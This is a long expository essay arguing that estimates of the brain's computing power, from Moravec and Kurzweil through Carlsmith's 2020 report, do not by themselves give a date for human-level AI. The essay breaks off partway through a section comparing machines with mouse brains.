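# From computing power to AI capability: why calculations per second do not give a date for human-level intelligence

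## The forecast that equates computing power with intelligence

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often start from hardware. The forecaster estimates how much computing a human brain does, extends the long fall in the price of computing until an affordable machine does as much, and takes that year as the approximate date of machines with human abilities. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, made the best-known forecasts of this kind between the 1970s and the 2000s. Their inference is short:

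1. A human brain performs N operations per second.
2. A machine that people can afford will perform N operations per second in year T.
3. So human-level AI will arrive around year T.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated third premise, that a machine with the brain's speed will soon have the brain's abilities. Most of the argument about these forecasts is about that premise.

### Units and terms

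Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format akin to scientific notation. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures its speed. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Older writers used "calculations per second" or MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so 100 million MIPS is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. None of these units converts exactly into another, but the forecasts are so rough that they are given in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and a discrepancy of two or three times hardly matters.

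Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts the parameters to improve the results. The total FLOP this takes is the training compute. Each use of the finished model takes far fewer FLOP, and this amount is the inference compute. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, went through about five million games in training, according to *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020). A brain's operations per second correspond to the compute needed to run a model, and the three-line inference does not account for the compute needed to train one.

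"Human-level AI" has no agreed definition. John McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, described the goal as programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as humans do. Kurzweil used a stricter definition in a 2024 interview, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), in which the machine has to equal or beat any human at whatever that human can do. Transformative AI is a separate notion, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it resembles a human mind. People dispute what would qualify as transformative.

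### Kurzweil's chart

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 bought, in constant dollars. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would make a straight line, but the points bend upwards because the doubling time shrank from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to about one. Horizontal lines represent the brains of an insect, a mouse, one human and all humans. The forecast for each is the year in which the curve crosses its line.

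For the human line Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶. Ten billion such brains make 2 × 10²⁶. The curve comes from a formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines, where S is the number of calculations per second per $1,000:

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For the year 2000, this gives about 2.5 billion. The result passes the figure for one human brain late in 2023 and the figure for all human brains in 2049, the years Kurzweil announced. One cent would buy computing power equal to one human brain's around 2037.

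Kurzweil later revised these numbers slightly. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved his estimate of the brain's computing power but kept the same dates. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), he returned to the larger estimate but gave an earlier date for reaching it.

| Kurzweil's text | One human brain, calculations per second | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys all human brains |
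|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 essay | 2 × 10¹⁶ | around 2023 | around 2049 |
| 2005 appendix | 10¹⁶ | around 2023 | around 2049 |
| 2008 article | 2 × 10¹⁶ | around 2020 | by 2055 |

The dates listed with the formula cover only the two human lines. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) placed a $1,000 computer already at the insect level and the human brain about a billion times higher, which puts the insect near 10⁷ calculations per second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, rated a housefly ten times higher, at 100 MIPS. The mouse line is somewhere between insect and human, but neither list of dates gives a number for it. Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, complained that defenders of the chart allow such labels to shift by a year or two either way and rarely ask whether brains belong on a chart of computers.

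Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain figure would move the date by only a few years, because the curve is so steep. By his formula, the computing power for a brain a thousand times more demanding would reach the $1,000 price eight or nine years later. But this defence covers only the value of N, and it depends on prices falling on schedule. They fell somewhat more slowly. By Carlsmith's figures, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10¹³ per $1,000. The formula gives 10¹⁵ for 2020 and 10¹³ for 2013. This puts the delay at roughly seven years, but the comparison is inexact because a FLOP is not the same as one of Kurzweil's calculations. The error is modest for an extrapolation from 2001, and most of the forecast's problems lie elsewhere.

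Kurzweil's most famous forecast is that the "singularity", a change so fast that it would break the continuity of human history, will come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his arithmetic. He projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world will spend $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly the capacity of all living humans. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s because each year's machines will then add a billion times as much. AI Impacts could find no reason why a billion should be the right multiple, or why matching the whole of humanity in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. In March 2025 Kurzweil still held to 2045, and to 2029 for human-level AI, and told an audience in Barcelona that in 1999 he had derived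 the 2029 date from the price curve for computing.

### Whether hardware or ideas set the pace

The oldest disagreement about this inference was between Moravec and his adviser, McCarthy. In the early 1970s, Moravec was working on stereoscopic vision and found the laboratory's mainframe far too slow to do it in real time, and vision is only part of what a nervous system does. McCarthy believed that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled the joking version of this requirement as "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

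McCarthy held the same position in 2007, writing that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". McCarthy reasoned that a program can do only what its designers understand well enough to put into it. That would explain why machines had some abilities that children acquire as teenagers but lacked others that two-year-olds have, which a lack of speed would not easily explain. It also means that when a machine needs an enormous amount of computation to equal a person, this is evidence that its designers are missing an idea. Most researchers thought that fundamental ideas were still missing, and since nobody can schedule their discovery, McCarthy held that nobody could predict the date of human-level AI.

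Moravec replied that AI's long stagnation, which others blamed on a lack of ideas, seemed to him to come from a lack of computing power. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became cheaper, but budgets shrank just as fast, from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Power then rose to 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997, and within those few years machines were reading text, recognising speech and steering vehicles across the country.

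Moravec and McCarthy both used chess as evidence. Moravec pointed out that programs had climbed from the bottom of the human range in 1956 to world-champion strength in 1997 with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined. McCarthy found that increase embarrassing because the programs had substituted computation for understanding. He thought Go, where this substitution did not work, showed how little anyone understood.

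The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out a weakness in Moravec's historical evidence. Progress in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had followed machine speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought speed was the bottleneck there. They had chosen problems where they thought the bottleneck was knowledge, and Moravec had not shown that faster machines would help with those. Hanson also asked whether, if machine speed determines the rate of progress, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

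Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100 MIPS computer and the price of computing halves every year. Their machines reach the 100 million MIPS of a brain in year 20. With half as many researchers, each with twice the computing, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten, each with a supercomputer, it is ready in year 14. However, Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. If the number of people trying things also matters, the hardware date is the earliest possible date, and the actual date could be much later.

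McCarthy's side of the argument has held up less well in one respect. The systems that now do general intellectual work learned their abilities from data, using huge amounts of computation, and their makers poorly understand how they work. A program that learned this way also beat the best human Go players. Researchers therefore found a route that needs a lot of computing before they found one that needs little, if one exists. This doesn't prove that a 1977 computer could not have done the same work with a good enough program.

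### Why the software was supposed to follow

Neither forecaster thought that hardware would be enough. Kurzweil called it a "necessary but not sufficient condition", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he described the software as the more controversial half of the forecast. Each had a separate argument for why the software would arrive roughly on time.

Moravec argued from evolution that a feasible amount of trial and error should be enough to produce intelligent machines. Natural selection had produced intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including the failures, and engineers had already reproduced much of its progress. He expected a commercial robotics industry to pay for the work, because robots cannot leave the hard parts of a problem to a human user. Hanson replied that this was only the start of a model. It still lacked the number of trials needed, the cost of each,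 and how the number of trials grows with the number of researchers. Without those, the argument makes eventual success plausible but gives no basis for estimating the year.

Kurzweil expected researchers to develop intelligent software by copying the brain. He argued that scanners were improving exponentially, that working models of brain regions followed soon after the scans, and that by 2029 researchers would largely have mastered what the Scientific American article calls "the software for intelligence". AI Impacts observed that Kurzweil predicts fast software development but never measures its progress in years or compares it with the hardware curve, so the software and hardware could easily arrive decades apart. The strongest AI systems did not come from brain scans. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also mentions a route he found less compelling, in which large neural networks would learn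 language and then read all the world's literature. That is much closer to how developers train models today.

Carlsmith restated the old objection in terms that fit this kind of AI: having the hardware to run a system is not enough, because someone also needs the hardware and data to train it. Training turns computation into software that no one would otherwise know how to write. Part of what McCarthy regarded as a shortage of ideas therefore becomes a computing requirement, measured in FLOP, that a forecaster can at least try to estimate. This requirement is different from the quantity on Kurzweil's chart. Moravec partly anticipated it in 1998, when he described factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would train a program once and copy it into any number of machines. Yet he based his forecast of the 2020s on the price of the robot's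 processor.

### The choices inside the inference

Anyone who wants a date from the three lines has to fill in several things that they leave blank.

1. **The brain figure.** Moravec's own estimate went from 10¹² operations per second in 1974 to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, the later two by scaling up from the retina. Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ becomes 10¹⁹ if the machine has to simulate the fine behaviour of every neuron.
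2. **Training or running.** N is a speed, and training compute is a total. Turning one into the other requires an assumption about how long the machine must learn, and from what.
3. **The algorithms.** A better program needs fewer operations for the same result, so the N that matters can fall while the brain stays as it is. McCarthy's whole case was that it could fall a very long way.
4. **The abilities.** Kurzweil counted musical talent, moving through the physical world and responding to emotion as parts of human-level intelligence. An operation count does not show which of these a machine will have, or whether it will get them all at about the same time.
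5. **The threshold.** "Affordable" has meant a project of a few billion dollars, a $10,000 computer and a $1,000 one, all in Moravec's successive forecasts. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match a brain by 2010 and personal computers only around 2020, so the choice of budget alone was worth ten years. What the machine has to match, one person, the best person in each field or all of humanity, moves the date further still.

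## Estimating how much computing a brain does

A brain does not execute a list of instructions, so nobody can measure its speed as they would a computer's. Forecasters estimate N, the brain's operations per second, indirectly. Moravec scaled up from the retina and got 10¹⁴, while Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons and got 2 × 10¹⁶, which is 200 times as high. Other estimates are much further apart.

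### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs perform some of the same operations, so Moravec could use it to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions. About a million nerve fibres lead from the retina into the brain. Each carries signals about one patch of the image, indicating an edge or a movement there. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, costed this work with one multiplication:

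1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

A robot vision program needs 100 instructions for one detection. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, with a million detections in each, so matching it would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling up by size gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

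Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. The estimate is for efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons together without imitating each one.

Moravec had published lower figures before. In a 2004 account of these forecasts, he explained what had changed each time:

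| Date | Starting point | How Moravec reached the whole brain | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain, compared with those in computer circuits | Direct count | 10¹² |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, at 10⁹ | Number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| 1990s | Retina, at 10⁹ | Volume | 10¹⁴ |

The last two rows use the same figure for the retina. The brain estimate rose tenfold because Moravec switched from scaling by neuron count to scaling by volume. He did so because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The estimate based on neuron count also depends on which counts are used. The 1998 chapter gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would put the brain at 10¹² calculations per second rather than 10¹³.

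The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examined this scaling step in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found that the brain exceeds the retina by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in neurons, 4,000 to 100,000 in volume, about 4,000 in energy use, and 100,000 to a million in synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Depending on the measure, Moravec's estimate of 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina scales to between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the brain. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because brain tissue and retinal tissue have different structures. Moravec replied that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue because vision matters so much, in which case scaling up from the retina would overstate the brain's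 total.

Moravec's 10⁹ also leaves out some of what a retina does. Besides detecting edges and motion, a retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in brightness and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the signals that individual retinal output cells send when the eye sees natural images. Carlsmith estimates that two such networks need about 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, or 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ for a whole retina. These totals are four and five orders of magnitude above Moravec's figure, and scaling them up gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

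Part of the gap arises because predicting every signal from a cell is harder than finding edges. Carlsmith also suspected that these networks were larger than necessary. One needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the signals of 2,500 cells from an image of 50 by 50 pixels. An ordinary image classifier uses about half as much computation to name the objects in ten images a second, each 224 by 224 pixels.

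### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the computing needed to run a model of the brain's working parts. The functional method starts with a program that can do the job of one part of the brain and scales up its computing needs to the whole brain, as Moravec did. The limit method calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method bases its estimate on how much information the brain moves around. Carlsmith's conclusion relies mostly on the mechanistic method.

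That method counts spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another across synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Their average rate of activity is hard to measure, partly because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells, so Carlsmith relied mainly on energy. Lennie (2003) calculated from the energy cost of a spike that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire about 0.16 times per second on average. At 1.8 times per second they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1:

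(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

The estimate also depends on how much arithmetic each of these events requires. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the synapse's weight. Computing this takes one addition, or 1 FLOP. At the high end, Carlsmith allowed 100 FLOP. This covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for whatever else might matter. Multiplying the low event rate by 1 FLOP and the high rate by 100 FLOP gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

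Kurzweil's estimate has the same form. He assumes 10¹⁴ connections, each performing 200 calculations per second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If each connection instead carries at most one spike per second and each spike takes 1 FLOP to model, the same brain needs only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Kurzweil's figure is higher mainly because he assumes a higher rate per connection.

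Neurons also have to "decide" when to fire, and a simulation has to compute this. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

| Model of one neuron | Arithmetic | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit of an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
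| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10¹⁷ |

The brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, yet the computing totals for neurons and synapses are similar because these neuron models recompute every neuron at every time step, not only when it fires. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was more detailed than the tasks require, and had the impression that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

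An estimate must also include learning, because the brain changes its synapses as it works. The standard method of training artificial networks takes roughly twice as much computing as running a network without changing it, and some proposed models of biological learning take more. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per spike, which leaves the range unchanged. Non-neuronal cells and chemical messengers that spread through the tissue also affect what the brain does, but they mostly act more slowly or less precisely than spikes, so Carlsmith guessed that they add little to the total.

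The estimates for synapses, firing and learning are all at most 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Carlsmith acknowledged that he chose the ends of the ranges without a firm principle and not independently of one another. The result also depends heavily on counting a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s before any further detail is added.

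### Estimates from vision and energy

For the functional method, Carlsmith compared image classifiers with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. The classifier EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The estimate assumes that classifying images takes 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's, and that a classifier as robust as a person would need 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. These assumptions give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other plausible inputs give from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

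Carlsmith put little weight on these numbers. People recognise far more than the classifier's 1,000 categories, and the visual cortex does much besides classifying. For example, it responds to the animal's own movements and fills in gaps in what the eye sees. More precise measurements would not settle what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces, because the two may not be comparable in that way.

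The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to reproduce each operation, then reproducing the brain's computation takes at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

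Neither condition is a law of physics, since a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything. But nothing known about the brain suggests it operates near this limit. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. For this reason, several physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith interviewed were confident that the true requirement is well below the ceiling.

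Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Both are personal judgements on a question on which neuroscientists have no consensus. Carlsmith also warned that the choice of interviewees may have favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

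### Why "equivalent" has no single answer

Carlsmith avoided saying that the brain is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and explained why with an analogy. In it, you want to build a brick bridge across a river and need to know whether you have enough bricks, but the only example you can study is an old bridge. If it is brick, you can count the bricks. If it is steel, you can work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough. That may not be the smallest number you could use, because the old bridge may be a wasteful design. If someone asks how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to, the question has no answer until they say what they want to know.

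Carlsmith separated four things that people could mean by the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s:

1. The least that could perform the same tasks by any method.
2. The least that could perform them in a way that resembles the brain's.
3. The least that could perform them with software that people could realistically find.
4. Whatever number best completes an analogy with an ordinary computer.

The least computing needed to match the brain's abilities by any method could be far below anything a study of the brain would show. If the method must resemble the brain's, someone has to decide how much resemblance is enough. For example, a program might divide its work between two halves as the brain does but use completely different methods within each half. Nothing in neuroscience determines whether that is enough resemblance.

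For the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil, this means that if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, hardware would be sufficient by the year an affordable machine reaches that speed, provided that someone had the software. A better method might need less, so suitable hardware could have existed years earlier. The software that people can actually find may also need more computing than the brain does, in which case the forecast date is too early. Forecasters most need an estimate in Carlsmith's third sense, but the anatomy of the brain provides the least evidence about it.

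### How complicated a single neuron is

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from attempts to imitate single neurons. David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random input to the synapses of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from these receptors, which make the effect of one input depend on others nearby.

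Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the 10¹⁵ he thought was probably enough. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) gives the network's depth as five hidden layers, whereas Carlsmith, working from a 2020 preprint, used seven. Removing two later layers of the same width would reduce the computation by only about an eighth, because the layer that processes the neuron's 1,278 inputs accounts for more than half of it.

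Carlsmith gave several reasons for not adopting this number:

- A smaller network might do as well, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought this likely.
- They aimed to predict individual spikes and voltages very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require.
- Needing a large network to predict something does not mean that the thing can do what the network can. A supercomputer may be necessary to predict a hurricane, but the hurricane cannot do the supercomputer's work.

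To address the last of these, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to train a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. Success would make the high figure much more believable. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, very much doubted that a neuron could do this. A neuron can do more than the simplest artificial unit, though. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* cites work by Aizenbud and colleagues in which the branches of one neuron solve XOR, which means responding only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

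Carlsmith's report also gives an argument from the technical adviser Dario Amodei that imitating this extra ability takes little additional computing. A neuron receives its inputs on dendrites, fibres that branch like a tree. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes 1,000 FLOP and turning the sum into an output takes perhaps 10, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and transform the result before passing it on, the total rises only to 1,120. A tree cannot have more such branching points than inputs, so the computing required can increase by a factor of about 11 at most.

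This works well for a simulation that processes every input at every time step. It works less well for Carlsmith's lower estimate, which counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. In that case, recomputing a hundred or a thousand dendritic branches every millisecond could multiply the total by a hundred or a thousand. Carlsmith considered dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing decisions require.

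Newer work on recorded brain activity favours the lower estimates. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, modelled neurons from several brain regions and species using only the separate effect of each input, with no interactions between inputs. These models are mathematically equivalent to a standard artificial neuron, and they explained most of the variability in the recorded activity. This does not contradict Beniaguev and colleagues, because they gave a simulated neuron random input to see what it could do, while Lynn looked at what real neurons mostly do. Nobody knows whether the brain's harder tasks depend on the variability that Lynn's models leave unexplained.

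A machine also doesn't have to divide its complexity among its units the way the brain does. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes artificial networks in which researchers could vary the number of units and the complexity of each one separately. When the total number of parameters is fixed, there is a trade-off between the two, because more complex units leave room for fewer of them. So even if real neurons are complex, an engineer might do the same job with a larger number of simple units.

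### Copying the brain and doing without its details

The highest figures in the literature are for a different project, whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take at various levels of detail. By Carlsmith's account, their figures run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that includes the random behaviour of individual molecules. At a workshop on the subject, most participants thought the necessary level of detail lay between a network of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a model that includes the cell's chemistry, at 10²⁵ FLOP/s. However, the participants were not a typical sample of neuroscientists, and Carlsmith noticed that the 10¹⁸ figure seemed inconsistent with the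 method used for the others.

Most of this detail is unnecessary if a machine only has to do what people can do. Even counting neurons and synapses may be more detail than needed. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain appears to compensate by having many of them represent the same thing. One 2017 study suggested that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. If a program could work with those ten quantities directly, it might need far less than 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith said this was the first thing he would investigate with more time.

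Applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip shows how much it could overestimate. Nvidia's V100, an AI chip that Carlsmith used for comparison, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. No one knows the corresponding factor for the brain. Carlsmith added that the method's estimate could also be too low, if a model at the chosen level of detail could not do the brain's tasks.

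Leaving out the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, would reduce the computing needed by less than a factor of ten. It contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people live without one. But it seems to use a much smaller share of the brain's energy, and people without it usually have difficulties with movement or thinking. Even if it did 80% of the brain's computing, leaving it out would reduce the total only fivefold.

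### Memory and communication

FLOP/s measures only arithmetic. A computer also has to store data and move it to the processor in time, and for brain simulations this is often harder than the arithmetic. Eugene Izhikevich, whose neuron model appears in the table above, once simulated a network so large that its synaptic weights would have filled 10,000 terabytes. The computer did not have that much memory, so the program regenerated the connections at every time step.

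Moravec estimated the brain's memory at one byte per synapse, or 10¹⁴ bytes for 100 trillion synapses. That is 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each of the brain's estimated 100 million MIPS. Moravec noted that computers had had about the same ratio for decades, but the match depends on both rough estimates being right. Carlsmith compared a similar memory estimate, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes, with the 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes on a V100 chip. Storing the synapses of one brain would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, although ten of them perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

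Communication in the brain looks easier to estimate than computation. Christiano's rough estimate is that the brain moves 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. The V100 chip moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its own memory and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips, which is 10 and 300 times the brain's estimated rates. In a simple version of the communication method, the system that communicates more probably also computes more, so the brain would perform no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. By the same logic, the V100's much smaller memory would be evidence that the brain computes more. Carlsmith did not check these figures closely and gave them little weight.

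AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, measured communication differently. A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points with connections, or edges, between them. A standard test for supercomputers times how fast the machine can search a huge random graph, and reports the result in traversed edges per second (TEPS). A brain can't take the test, but its neurons and synapses form a graph, and each spike through a synapse follows one edge. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies the two quantities:

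(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The American supercomputer Sequoia held the record at the time, at 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, therefore estimated the brain's performance at between one and thirty times Sequoia's. Renting computing power equal to the brain's would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. If the price fell tenfold every four years, which Grace called a fairly wild guess, it would reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, or between 2022 and 2029.

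The comparison assumes that following an edge in the test is as good as a spike, and that the shape of the graph makes little difference. Points in the test graphs have 32 connections on average, while neurons have several thousand. AI Impacts expected this gap to matter little, because search time depends mainly on the total number of edges.

AI Impacts presented traversed edges per second (TEPS) as a relatively independent check on estimates in FLOP/s, but it is less independent of Carlsmith's estimate, because both start by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate. To convert the result to FLOP/s, Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, while AI Impacts used the ratio it found across eight supercomputers, 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. AI Impacts' ratio puts the brain at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but it depends on how engineers designed those machines and has changed over time.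 As chips' arithmetic speed grows faster than their communication speed, the same method will give a higher estimate for the same brain.

### What the uncertainty means in years

An error in N moves the forecast date by the time it takes computing to grow by the same factor. If computing grows g-fold each year, then

years = log(size of the error) ÷ log(g)

If compute per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, it will take about 29 years to increase by the four orders of magnitude between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If the relevant quantity is instead the training compute of the largest AI models, and it grows fivefold a year, the same increase will take about six years.

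| Range of brain estimates, FLOP/s | Orders of magnitude | Years at 1.37-fold | Years at fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 4 | 29 | 6 |
| From "probably enough" to "very probably enough", 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ | 6 | 44 | 9 |
| The emulation workshop's range, 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | 7 | 51 | 10 |

The slower rate applies to anyone with a fixed budget, such as the buyer of Kurzweil's $1,000 computer. At this steady rate, a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the projected date by 22 years, rather than the eight or nine implied by Kurzweil's accelerating curve.

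The faster rate applies to developers who also spend more each year. In the six years it takes to gain four orders of magnitude at that rate, cheaper computing contributes only a factor of six. Developers would have to make up the remaining factor of about 1,650 by buying more chips or running them for longer. A project that began at $10 million would end at around $16 billion. That growth can't continue indefinitely, and once it stops, the uncertainty in N again corresponds to decades. Growth in training compute also shows only how fast the largest projects' resources are increasing, not how fast their machines run.

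### One chip at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. That is ten times Moravec's 1998 figure for a human brain, and equal to the figure that Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough. Reaching Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ would take 20 such chips, and reaching the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range would take 100. Scaling up the seven-layer model of a neuron to a whole brain would take two million.

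If the middle estimates are right, a lack of computing speed no longer explains why a machine with this chip cannot do everything a person can. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing a brain's 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take more than a thousand chips. A program that does not need to store every synapse might need far fewer, but nobody has written or trained a program that performs every human task on one chip.

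This failure does not refute Carlsmith's estimate, because he claimed only that suitable software could exist, not that anyone has it. It counts against the older forecasts' unstated assumption that the abilities would arrive soon after computers were fast enough. A single chip also could not train a large neural network in a reasonable time.

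## Testing the scale on bees, mice and other animals

Hardware that matches estimates of the human brain's computing power is new, but affordable machines passed the estimates for insects and mice years ago. If computing power determines ability, a machine with as much computing power as a mouse's brain should be able to do what a mouse does. Researchers can therefore test the forecasters' inference by comparing machines with animals, without waiting for human-level AI.

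### A figure for the mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, according to Mathis (2024), in *Adaptive Intelligence*, and a human has 86 billion, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. If every neuron needs the same amount of computation, the mouse's share of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain is

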